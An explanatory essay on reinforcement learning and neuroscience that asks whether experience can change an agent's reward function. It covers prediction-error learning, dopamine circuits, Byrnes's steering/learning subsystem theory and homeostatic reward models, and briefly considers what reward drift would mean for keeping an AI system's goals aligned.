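# Can an agent's reward system be reshaped by its own learning?

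## Reward, learned value and three ways a reward signal can change

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a number called reward. An agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, acts, receives reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it over time. Computer scientists use the method to train programs that play games, steer robots and write software. Neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn what is worth seeking. In the standard account, the rule that generates reward stays fixed while the agent's knowledge and habits change, and many plans for safe artificial intelligence (AI) assume this too. Animals complicate this account because, although they are born with some rewards built in, the brain circuits that handle reward change with experience. For example, a drug user comes to need larger doses, and people get used to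 a rise in pay. Researchers disagree about whether such changes alter the source of reward or only what the animal has learned to expect from it.

### The parts of a learner

A designer might give a battery-powered robot one point for each empty drink can it collects in an office, and take away three points whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. This scoring rule is the robot's *reward function*, the computation that turns an agent's situation into the reward signal it learns from. The robot's *policy* is how it chooses among searching, waiting and recharging. Its *value function* is a learned prediction of the reward that will follow from a situation or a plan.

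Reward and value can differ widely at the same moment. Standing at the charger earns the robot no reward, but the charger comes to have a high value because a full battery lets the robot collect cans. Agents of this kind choose by value because reward arrives too late to guide the choice. Since values are predictions of reward, there would be nothing to predict if the designer removed the scoring rule.

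The simplest rule for learning a value is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the present prediction, r is the reward that arrives, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The agent compares what it got with what it expected and moves its expectation part of the way towards what it got. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, trace the rule to early models of learning by Bush and Mosteller, and point out that it amounts to a weighted average of past rewards. The difference in the brackets, r − V, is the prediction error in its simplest form. It drives all the learning, and when it is zero the prediction stays where it is.

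### A learning signal that fades while reward stays the same

Suppose that a bell always comes just before a squirt of juice, that the juice always yields a reward of 10, and that the animal initially expects no reward. Let α be 0.5, so that each trial moves the prediction halfway to the actual reward.

| Squirt | Prediction beforehand | Reward | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
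| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 10 | 1.25 |

The error halves each time and is about 0.02 by the tenth squirt. The juice and the reward function stay the same, and the learning signal shrinks only because the prediction gets closer to the actual reward.

Another animal might never learn what the bell means, so its prediction stays at 0, but have a reward function that weakens with use, so that successive squirts of juice yield 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Its prediction errors would be the same as those in the table, and an experimenter who recorded only the errors could not tell the two animals apart. The experimenter could distinguish them by giving juice without the bell. The error would jump back to 10 in the animal that learned, because it predicts 0 when there is no bell, but would stay small in the animal whose reward weakened. A fading response alone therefore does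 not show that reward has changed.

The simple rule treats each trial as a single event, and for that reason it cannot explain why a trained animal reacts to the bell as well as to the juice. Computer scientists dealt with this in the 1980s by cutting time into small steps. In their method, temporal difference learning, the *reward prediction error* is the reward received, plus newly predicted reward, minus what the agent had predicted:

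δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant reward count for less than near reward. With γ close to 1, an unexpected bell raises a trained animal's prediction from 0 to 10 before any juice has come, so δ = 0 + 10 − 0 = 10. When the juice arrives on time, δ = 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, so training has moved the positive error from the juice to the bell. If the juice fails to arrive, δ = 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, a negative error that is possible only because the animal has learned to expect juice.

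Neuroscientists recording from monkeys in the 1990s found cells that behave much like this. They were dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine over wide areas of the brain. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) report in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons recorded in those experiments fitted the pattern. Activity in these neurons can also cause learning. Leon Kamin had shown that rats which already know that one cue predicts an outcome learn almost nothing about a second cue presented alongside it. The error rule explains this effect, called blocking, because an outcome the rats already expect produces no error to drive new learning. In a later experiment that Dudhabhate and Costa describe, researchers used light to switch on rats' dopamine neurons during this procedure, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

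Leaving out the bell also produces the result the theory predicts. In trained animals, the dopamine response to a fully predicted reward falls, but it returns when experimenters deliver the reward without the cue. However, Bech and colleagues report that the response to predicted reward disappears altogether in monkeys but usually not in mice. They suggest that mice may judge time less precisely, or may have had less training, so the reward still surprises them a little.

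Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, tested this more directly by removing part of the prediction. They trained thirsty mice to associate an odour with a drop of water, and on a few trials they gave the water without the odour. On alternate days they injected either salt solution or muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the nucleus accumbens, a region that earlier work had linked to learned value. With the accumbens silenced, dopamine neurons responded much more strongly to predicted water and less to the odour, but their response to unpredicted water did not rise. If training had reduced the reward value of water, silencing a prediction probably would not have restored it. The experiment covered only a few days of drinking water, and months of drug use might affect the same circuit quite differently.

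Dopamine neurons differ from one another, so a response that persists is no better evidence of learning than one that fades. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* reports that one group of cells stopped responding to predicted reward, while another group, which sends its fibres to a different area, kept responding strongly. Recording from only one group could therefore mislead a researcher about how much the animal has learned.

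### Where these quantities sit in the brain

The dopamine neurons that matter most for reward lie in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain. They make up about 60 per cent of its neurons, and most of the others are inhibitory. Bech and colleagues review experiments in mice in which the inhibitory cells fired according to how much reward the mouse expected, and subtracted that expectation from the dopamine neurons' response. On this evidence, dopamine neurons broadcast the error δ rather than the reward r.

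Their main target is the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that includes the nucleus accumbens. Much of what corresponds to V seems to be located there. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, constantly sends striatal cells signals about what the animal perceives and is doing. Experiments on slices of mouse brain show how dopamine could turn those signals into values. When a fibre from the cortex and a striatal cell of the right type fire together, and dopamine arrives within about a second, the connection between them grows stronger and can stay so for hours. This is close to the update rule, in which a positive error raises the value of whatever came just before. Neuroscientists call any lasting change in neural circuits caused by activity or experience *plasticity*.

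Campbell and colleagues watched this loop form in living mice. They paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the accumbens and gave no food or water. Over training, one class of accumbens cells responded more and more to the odour, though never to the dopamine itself, as one would expect of a prediction. The researchers then used light to activate cells of that class in untrained mice. Dopamine neurons fired when the stimulation began, and their firing dipped when it ended, which is roughly what the formula for δ gives when a value rises and then falls. The values in this circuit are learned, but the wiring that converts them into errors appears to be there from the start.

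The source of r is harder to find. The usual candidates are the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that monitors the body's needs, and the brainstem below it. Both are old structures with much genetically specified wiring, and both send fibres to the dopamine neurons. Signals of hunger, thirst and social need reach the hypothalamus, and its responses take on reward value through its connections with the ventral tegmental area, according to *Area-specific analysis of the distribution of hypothalamic neurons*. Most of those connections come from its lateral part. Electrical stimulation there makes rodents eat voraciously, and they will press a lever to get more stimulation, as *Hormones and Neuropeptide Receptor Heteromers in the Ventral Tegmental Area* recounts. But an electrode also excites fibres passing through the area, so the lever-pressing suggests, but does not prove, that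 reward originates at the stimulated site.

Nobody has yet found a pathway that carries r alone. The pedunculopontine nucleus, a brainstem input to the dopamine neurons, is a promising candidate because its cells respond to reward in rats, mice, cats and monkeys. But *Reward and Behavioral Factors Contributing to the Tonic Activity* reports that some of those cells fire according to the size of the reward a monkey expects. The problem seems to be general. *Minimal Circuit Model of Reward Prediction Error Computations* cites recordings from seven areas that feed the dopamine neurons, in which many cells responded to both the predictive cue and the reward. Expectation and reward therefore seem to be mixed before they reach the place where the theory would subtract one from the other. The idea that the hypothalamus and brainstem supply reward while the striatum and cortex supply predictions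 is a reasonable working hypothesis, but not an established anatomical fact.

Dopamine is also an imperfect measure of reward. In the upper part of the striatum it follows movement more than reward, and at the rear it responds to loud, unexpected sounds and mice use it to learn to avoid threats, as Bech and colleagues describe. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* indicates that animals also need dopamine to learn about events that carry no reward. A change in dopamine may therefore be unrelated to reward in the sense used here.

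Writing about addiction and pleasure often refers to the "reward circuit", or reward system. Neuroscientists usually mean the ventral tegmental area and the places its dopamine fibres reach, above all the striatum and parts of the cortex. They named the circuit for its role in making animals approach things, work for them and learn about them. This requires both a source of reward and a store of predictions, so the name covers both. When researchers report that cocaine rewires the reward circuit, they may mean that it strengthens connections from cortex to striatum. Those connections are learned values on the map above, and the reward function may be unchanged. The researchers may also mean a change further upstream. To tell which, a reader needs to know which cells changed and what those cells compute.

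### What exactly might change

Experience could alter an animal's learned predictions, as in the table above. It could also alter how much reward a thing yields. Or it could alter which things yield reward in the first place. A little notation keeps these apart. Write the reward from a thing x as

r = g × c(x) − b

where c(x) is the *content* of the reward function, a list of what is rewarding and by how much; g is a volume control, or size; and b is a baseline. Let sugar have c = 10 and a flash of light c = 0, with g = 1 and b = 0 to begin with. If g falls to 0.5, sugar yields 5 and the light still yields nothing. If instead b rises to 3, sugar yields 7 and the light, once a matter of indifference, now counts as a small loss. If c(light) rises from 0 to 4, the animal has a new reward. The learned prediction V appears nowhere in the formula and can change while everything in it stays the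 same.

Hunger is the most familiar example of a change in the size of a reward. *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation* summarises earlier experiments in which animals worked less for food once they had eaten their fill. Food is a *primary reward* (also called an *innate reward*), meaning one that needs no learning, and its size depends on the state of the body. Predictions about food do not always change with that state. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) describes an experiment that Balleine published in 1992. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and Balleine then let some of them eat until they were full. While the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones did. Once it delivered food again, the full rats gave up after a few tries. The natural interpretation is that the food stopped being rewarding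 as soon as the rats were full, but their prediction stayed high until they ate some on a full stomach, because they had only ever eaten this food when hungry.

Whether the reward function changed in those rats depends on what counts as its input. If the function takes in both the food and the state of the stomach, it can stay the same while its output rises and falls with every meal. Daily hunger is therefore weak evidence against a fixed reward function. Lasting changes are harder to reconcile with one, because plasticity alters how the circuit responds to the same food in the same bodily state. Even then, it matters whether the plasticity adjusts a particular setting by a rule that evolution laid down in advance or can end in a vast number of different states.

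A change in content is the most radical possibility and the hardest to demonstrate, because a new reward looks very much like a new prediction. A rat that presses a lever to switch on a light may want the light, or it may expect food to follow. Rigoli distinguishes ends, which are valuable in themselves, from means, which are worth only what they lead to. An *acquired reward* is a once neutral thing that an agent has come to seek for its own sake. Rigoli thinks experience can alter the size of primary rewards, even dramatically, as repeated use alters the value of a drug, but is unlikely to erase them. That seems right for food and pain, though Rigoli offers it as a judgement, not a measured result.

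These differences also apply to machines, where simple arithmetic shows the effects of some of them. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change an agent's best policy, and neither does subtracting the same constant from every step of a task that never ends. But if the reward for only one thing is halved, the agent will give that thing up for less of other rewards. A new entry in c(x) can also give the agent a goal that nobody chose. Someone who wants an AI system to keep its purposes can therefore tolerate a lot of drift in g and b, provided it affects all rewards alike, but has reason to fear drift in c.

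### The assumption under test

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the computation producing an agent's reward can stay fixed while everything else in the agent learns. It defines that computation as outside the agent, even when the machinery is inside the same body, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This definition is harmless for mathematical purposes, but it does not show that any particular brain or computer keeps its reward computation separate from the parts that learn.

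Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have practical reasons to want the assumption to be true. What a large network has learned is extremely hard to read, and nobody can write it out in advance. A reward function might be short enough to write down, inspect and argue about. If it also stays fixed, a designer can put the intended values there and let the agent learn everything else. Some proposals for brain-like AI copy the anatomical map quite closely, with a large part that learns from scratch and a small hard-wired part, modelled on the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies the system's drives. Humans are then the working example, because they learn almost everything they know and still keep their innate drives.

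If experience can rewrite the small part as well, the example supports the opposite conclusion. The designer's specification would describe only what the agent seeks at first, and what it sought later would depend on its experience. Tests of the original reward function would be weak evidence about the one the agent has a year later. Even a fixed reward function would not be enough to make an AI system safe, because it could reward the wrong thing. Many current systems also depart from the simple picture because their reward comes from a reward model, a network that has learned to score behaviour.

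Animals are the best-studied learners with built-in reward, and there are three competing views of how experience affects them. The first is that the reward function is fixed and experience alters only the predictions based on it. The second is that reward itself changes, but only through built-in rules that adjust its size or baseline without changing what is rewarding. The third, which Rigoli defends, is that experience can turn neutral things into rewards in their own right, so part of the reward function is itself learned. On all three views, experience changes the brain's reward circuit, so merely finding such a change does not favour any of them.

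## The view that the reward function is fixed and only predictions are learned

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has developed this view in more detail than most. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which acquires its knowledge during the animal's life, and a Steering Subsystem, which sends out reward using circuits specified by the genome. On his account, a person who wants to get out of debt has no inborn drive about debt, but has learned to associate being free of it with things that inborn drives reward. Byrnes holds that every motivation, including curiosity and the wish to behave well, ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem.

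### Learning from scratch

*"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume to the Learning Subsystem. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the brain, and the cerebellum, at the back, about 10 per cent. Cortex is used broadly here and includes the hippocampus, which stores memories, and part of the amygdala, which is best known for its role in fear. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

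Byrnes says a part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is initially no more useful to the animal than chance and improves only through learning. An artificial network that starts with random connection strengths meets this definition, and so does an empty flash drive. The genome still contributes a great deal, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the learning rate, which can differ between regions and change with age. Learning from scratch is also compatible with instinct. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song from birth but has no instructions for producing one. Every bird of the species would learn the right song by trial and error, and people would reasonably call the song innate.

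He compares the Steering Subsystem to what programmers call business logic, the part of a program that spells out many specific rules, as in tax software. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a human's might reward gaining status, so broadly similar learning machinery produces very different behavior. Some of the rules bypass learning. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes them run.

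### Why inborn drives would need their own detectors

Byrnes's main argument is that a genome cannot specify connections to cells whose responses are learned. Suppose natural selection favours mice that flee from hawks. An adult mouse's visual cortex may well contain cells that respond to a dark shape growing larger overhead, and connecting those cells to the running circuit would make the mouse flee. But if the visual cortex learns from scratch, experience determines which cells these are, and they will differ from one mouse to the next. The genome is complete before the mouse has seen anything, so it cannot specify a connection to them. Mice flee without practice, so they must have another detector, whose cells sit in the same place and respond to the same thing in every mouse. Byrnes identifies it with the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that processes vision and turns the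 eyes.

The same reasoning applies to reward, since a sweet taste can be rewarding from birth only if some fixed circuit recognises it. It also implies that any sense that triggers inborn reactions should send copies of its signal to both the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. Taste fits this prediction, because its signals reach both the cortex and a nucleus in the lowest part of the brainstem. A programmer who wanted an AI system to value honesty would face the same difficulty as the genome, because training would determine where in the network the concept lay.

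The argument depends on the premise that useful cells turn up in unpredictable places. Byrnes defends it with the example of granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations so that later cells can pick out the useful combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Storing a single yes-or-no choice for each cell would take about six gigabytes, so the genome cannot list each connection. It could still specify the connections by a general rule, but genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells, which suggests that the details are random. A cell that receives a random mixture of signals can do nothing useful with it before learning.

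The view has to explain why a junior researcher feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist, since no inborn circuit could recognise a scientist. An essay in the magazine Asterisk sets out Byrnes's solution, a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. They belong to the Learning Subsystem, probably in the striatum, and each learns to predict one thing the Steering Subsystem is about to do, such as produce goosebumps, tears or reward. Each assessor starts with inputs from many cells, and learning strengthens the inputs that help it predict and weakens the others. For example, a baby laughs when it detects slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling. Its laughter assessor gradually learns which other situations have the same effect, until an awkward remark can also trigger laughter.

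Thought Assessors complicate the word "fixed", because the Steering Subsystem can use their output when it computes reward. One can write this as

r = f(s, A(s))

where s is the animal's situation, A is what the assessors have learned to make of it, and f is the inborn rule. Suppose f gives a reward of 5 whenever the assessors signal approval from someone admired. A child's assessors may respond to a teacher and an adult's to a famous scientist. The rule f is the same in both, yet the scientist's praise now yields 5 where it used to yield 0. If the reward function is f alone, it has stayed fixed. If it is the whole computation, as in the usual definition, experience has rewritten part of it. Byrnes's position is therefore best read as a claim about f.

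Songbirds illustrate the problem. According to Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to notes that come closer to the tutor's version or stray further from it. Two birds with the same genes but different tutors would learn from different standards. The rule "copy the tutor" may be inborn, but the brain scores each note against a remembered song. Byrnes, discussing the same dopamine signals, says he does not know whether the standard comes from the genome, from listening or from something more complicated.

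### Newborns and cell types

If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are useless until they learn, newborn animals must depend on the hypothalamus and brainstem for whatever they do well. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes them over slowly during the first year and beyond. This supports him, but newborns are difficult to study, and researchers have argued for decades over whether they imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue. Learning is also hard to rule out, because some can take place in the womb and an infant has been awake for about four million seconds by three months.

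Atlases of the mouse brain, which sort cells by the genes active in them, provide separate evidence. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, while deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most kinds of neuron. The number of cell types grows more slowly than the number of neurons in the learning regions and faster in the steering regions. They infer that a bigger cortex is mostly more copies of the same parts, like an artificial network with more parameters, whereas each drive or reflex needs its own parts. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of head muscles in order and keeps food out of the airway. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch or nausea, and electrical stimulation of the human midbrain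 and hypothalamus has produced despair and shame.

This is good evidence that the genome specifies these regions in unusual detail, but much weaker evidence that they stay as specified, because a highly specialised cell can still have adjustable connections. Chen and Macosko accept that puberty, body fat and social dominance change the relative strength of inborn drives. They also thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so their paper does not independently support that idea. The atlas that the Asterisk essay cites in support of Byrnes also comes from Chen and colleagues.

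The Asterisk essay similarly calls the Steering Subsystem "relatively static" and describes its capacity for rewiring as "dwarfed" by the cortex's. That is probably true, but the amount of rewiring is a poor measure of its importance. If a few connections in the hypothalamus determine how rewarding food or company is, a small change to them could change what billions of cortical cells learn.

### Turning a setting and learning something new

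Byrnes's view allows the hypothalamus to change, because he distinguishes two kinds of change that neuroscientists usually both call plasticity. His software example is the Linux operating system, whose code can modify itself. If someone turns debugging off, the system replaces its debugging steps with instructions that do nothing. A programmer specified both the trigger and the result of this change in advance. When a network learns to classify pictures, the training procedure is also written in advance, but the finished network could take an astronomical number of forms depending on the pictures it receives.

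The Linux case is an example of *preset adjustment*, in which a particular signal changes a particular setting in a way that evolution or a designer specified. Byrnes calls such settings "idiosyncratic mutable variables". He includes a connection in the hypothalamus that keeps a tally of a rodent's victories, strengthening as the animal wins fights and making it more aggressive. He also includes a change that raises a rat's baseline appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. The picture classifier is an example of *open-ended learning*, in which plasticity can end in a vast number of different states. The same chemical process might strengthen a connection in the cortex and in the hypothalamus, so an experimenter cannot tell from the chemistry alone which kind of change has occurred.

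He offers two ways to tell open-ended learning from a preset adjustment. One is to count the independent settings that experience can alter. There may be only one in a preset adjustment and millions in open-ended learning. The other is to ask whether a larger version would work better after training. A picture classifier usually improves with more neurons, but it is hard to say what a larger version of a tally of fights would be.

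Whether a reward function counts as fixed has to depend mainly on the number and variety of outcomes its changes can produce. If being governed by a rule written in advance were enough to make it fixed, no animal or machine could ever have a changing one, because every learning algorithm is such a rule, including whatever the cortex uses. In the notation introduced earlier, a preset adjustment can change the volume g, the baseline b or an existing entry such as c(salt), whereas open-ended learning in the reward function could add an entry for a flash of light or anything else the animal met. A designer could list the settings of the first kind of system and test the extremes, which would be hopeless for the second.

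### The grey zone

Byrnes accepts that a change could in principle fall between the two kinds, but reports that every example he has looked at is clearly one or the other. Two of his examples seem less clear.

The superior colliculus keeps maps of what an animal sees, what it hears and its eye movements, all aligned with one another. If the animal wears prism glasses that shift its view, the maps adjust. In an earlier post, *Neuroscience things that confuse me right now*, Byrnes admitted that "contrary to my neat theorizing" some learning does seem to happen there, and that he was unsure what was learned or what supplied the correct answer. By 2026 he had listed it as a preset adjustment. He says he does not know the details, but guesses that a glance which misses its target shifts the map slightly, and that the whole system may have about eight settings. Aligning two maps to a third would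 take eight if each needed a scale and an offset, both horizontally and vertically. With ten levels each, eight settings allow 100 million end states, though all of them are stretched or shifted versions of the same map. But if the colliculus corrects its maps point by point, it has far more settings, and the case for calling it preset is weaker.

Taste aversion is harder to classify. An animal that falls ill hours after eating something will then avoid its taste. The rule is very specific, linking only food with sickness and only within a certain period. But if the brain stores separately whether to avoid each taste, twenty tastes allow more than a million combinations, and storing more tastes would clearly be more useful. So the result looks open-ended even though the trigger looks preset. Byrnes has suggested that this may be real learning outside the Learning Subsystem, guessing that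 the brainstem or hypothalamus holds the store.

Later work may mean that Byrnes did not need to make this concession. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that brainstem neurons that respond to nausea in mice reactivate cells in the central amygdala that represent recently eaten food. Byrnes counts the central amygdala as part of the Learning Subsystem. But the memory's location does not show whether the taste itself has become unpleasant or only predicts illness, and Byrnes and those who think animals acquire new rewards disagree about this.

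### Smell as a test

Byrnes's prediction about smell is the best test so far because he derived it before he knew the anatomy. Many animals avoid the odour of a predator they have never met. If he is right, information about that odour must reach the hypothalamus or brainstem without passing through the cortex or any other part of the brain that learns from scratch.

In *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023), Byrnes had trouble finding the route. Only one paper, on rats, seemed to report direct fibres from the olfactory bulb, the first relay for smell, to the hypothalamus, and those fibres probably dealt with food. He gave a 50 per cent chance that such a direct route exists, and a 60 per cent chance that more study would lead him to move the medial amygdala from the Learning Subsystem to the Steering Subsystem. Over the following year he added a second paper that reported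 direct fibres. He also added another possible route, through an unusual part of the rodent olfactory bulb that seems to specialise in predator odours and pheromones. He still described himself as "mildly confused" in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025).

Experiments on mice suggest that the cortical amygdala, a region he had placed on the learning side, is involved in inborn reactions. *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odour-driven behaviour* reports that mice need a circuit from the olfactory bulb to this region for inborn attraction to and avoidance of odours, and that the circuit has a stereotyped layout. In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (2026), researchers used light to activate cells in the rear portion of the region. Activating cells at the front of that portion made mice avoid a place, while activating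 cells at the back attracted them. The front cells send fibres mainly to the medial amygdala and the back cells mainly to the nucleus accumbens. Recordings showed that the cells' activity identified the odour but not whether it was good or bad, so the reaction seems to depend on where the cells are and where their fibres go.

The genome can apparently link approach and avoidance to particular cells in tissue related to the cortex. This wiring is predictable, so it is consistent with Byrnes's argument, which is only that inborn reactions need predictable wiring. But it undermines the assumption that anyone can tell from the broad anatomy where such wiring will be. The direct route may exist as well, since silencing the cells in the 2026 experiments removed only part of the response.

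Byrnes could reassign the region to the Steering Subsystem, as he was already inclined to do with the medial amygdala. He has revised his classification before. The first version of his essay counted the whole telencephalon, the large upper part of the brain, as learning from scratch. In 2024 he removed the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum, and the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, which lowered his estimate of the learning share from 96 per cent to "more than 90". Such corrections are a normal part of science, but it would be circular to move a region because it performs an inborn function and then cite the new classification as evidence that inborn functions belong to the Steering Subsystem.

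Byrnes also suggests that the medial amygdala might begin life as a relay, passing each signal to a matching output, and that learning then modifies it. This would explain how a learning region could produce an inborn reaction. But by his own definition, a relay that works from birth does not learn from scratch. The idea is also a problem for the view that reward is fixed, because if inborn likes and dislikes pass through tissue that learns, experience may be able to change them.

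### What would count against it

A fair test would set the boundary between the reward system and the parts of the brain that learn predictions before looking at the result. Researchers could use cell types to do this, since they can count the kinds of neuron in a region such as the medial amygdala without asking what the region does. They would then give groups of animals very different experiences with neutral lights, sounds and smells, and look for lasting changes in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The view would survive if the groups differed only in the strength of existing appetites. It would fail if those regions came to generate reward for a different arbitrary stimulus in each group. To rule out a learned prediction arriving from elsewhere, the researchers would have to show that the reward persisted after the stimulus had stopped predicting anything else, and with input from the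 cortex, striatum and amygdala silenced. Experiments on plasticity in the hypothalamus bear directly on this question.

The wider claim about the cortex is harder to refute. A reader with a background in neuroscience objected in a comment on Byrnes's essay that animals raised with their eyelids closed still have cortical cells tuned to edges at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this holds without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the eye before it opens and might serve as training data. The reader answered that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the cortex, which supports Byrnes's claim. But if activity the body generates counts as experience, much of early development counts as learning, and the reader doubted that anyone can separate a brain's starting state from its later refinement.

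Much of the view is still hypothesis. Byrnes is unsure how mainstream it is, because few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He names the modeller Randall O'Reilly as someone who agrees about the cortex, and expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker to disagree strongly. He is confident mostly because he has spent years using this assumption to explain facts about the brain and behaviour without getting stuck. That deserves some weight, but a theory with a movable boundary and perhaps hundreds of unobserved Thought Assessors can be adjusted to fit many facts. The sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls it "far from validated in its details". Few neuroscientists would dispute that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn circuits for hunger, thirst and flight. But the fixed-reward view also requires those circuits to do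 little or no open-ended learning, which Byrnes claims only "so far as I can tell".

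## The view that reward adjusts itself by built-in rules

Byrnes treats preset adjustments as small exceptions in a mostly fixed system. On a second view, they are the main way reward changes. On this view, the body follows evolved rules that raise the reward for food when energy runs low and lower it after a meal, and the animal learns from the resulting reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory.

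### Reward as progress towards a set point

Textbook reinforcement learning takes reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin derive it from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity has a *set point*, the level that the regulating system works to keep. The *drive*, D, measures how far the body's present state, H, lies from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

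r = D(H) − D(H′)

where H′ is the state of the body afterwards. Suppose that energy is the only regulated quantity, that its set point is 100, and that a meal adds 10. The simplest drive is the distance from the set point, and another is the square of that distance.

| Energy before | Energy after | Reward if drive is distance | Reward if drive is distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 10 | 700 |
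| 80 | 90 | 10 | 300 |
| 95 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 110 | −10 | −100 |

At 80, the meal cuts the distance from 20 to 10, so the reward is 10. At 95, the animal ends up as far above the set point as it started below it, so the reward is zero. At 100, the same meal is a punishment. If reward depends on plain distance, a starving animal at 60 gains no more from a meal than a mildly hungry one at 80, whereas real rats work harder for food the hungrier they are. Squaring the distance fixes this by making the same meal more rewarding for the hungrier animal.

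Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula, in which a shortfall in one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. One version raises each shortfall to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. An animal with energy at 80 and plenty of water then gets a reward of 300 from the meal, as in the table. If it is also 30 units short of water, the same meal gives a reward of only about 79. This fits experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

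The main theorem is that an animal which maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as it can to the set point. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on until the body reaches its set point. With the discount factor γ from the first section, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

and collecting terms turns this into

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

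The animal cannot change D₀, so it can raise the total only by lowering the sum in the last brackets, its discounted deviation from the set point. If γ were exactly 1, that term would vanish, and every route to the set point would earn the same reward, including one that nearly killed the animal. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals prefer early rewards to late ones.

The reward then goes to an ordinary learning system, whose inputs include the state of the body as well as the surroundings. Such a system can learn to act before a need arises. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers their body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and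 Gutkin reproduced this pattern with a simulated agent that had a fixed set point.

Most of Keramati and Gutkin's evidence comes from simulations that match experiments other people had already done. They assume that set points stay fixed, and suggest that relaxing this assumption might explain drug tolerance. Their theory covers only rewards that help keep a bodily quantity near its set point. Nobody has identified a set point for novelty, and they say that extending the theory to novelty and social rewards remains a key challenge. Later work has mostly been about food. For example, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines the theory with deep neural networks to model eating over long periods.

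### Reward before digestion

Food takes a long time to digest, yet dopamine neurons respond as soon as an animal gets an unexpected bite. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell how well a food will meet the body's needs, and computes reward from that estimate. They support this with an experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and for the other it sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Only the first group took to the yellow key. But when animals received water by both routes, the combined amount determined when they stopped. So it seems that tasting water produces the reward, although water reduces thirst by either route.

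The estimate may come from evolution or from earlier learning, which matters for whether reward is fixed. If an animal learns that a certain flavour means calories, the reward for that flavour rises, although the set point and the drive formula stay the same. The reward computation then includes a learned quantity, much as it does in Byrnes's theory when the Steering Subsystem uses the output of a Thought Assessor. The formula still specifies in advance which bodily quantities affect reward.

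Overeating shows how hard it can be to tell which part of such a system has changed. Keramati and Gutkin give very tasty food a bonus, T, on top of its effect on the drive, so the food stays rewarding after the animal has had enough. With the squared drive, a bonus of T on a meal of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If the meal adds 10 and the bonus is 100, the animal behaves as if its set point were 5 higher. It would behave the same way if its brain underestimated its energy by 5. A researcher who saw only how much the animal ate could not tell these three faults apart.

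### A changing reward as a fixed function of a larger state

The reward for a meal in the table runs from 10 down to −10, but the formula that produced those numbers never changed. The same holds for any reward that changes by a fixed rule. Let s be the outside situation and h an internal state, such as the level of energy. Then

r = R(s, h) and h′ = U(h, s)

where R gives the reward, U describes how experience updates h, and neither R nor U ever changes. An observer who cannot see h will report that the reward for the same meal has changed. One who can see it will report a fixed function with two inputs.

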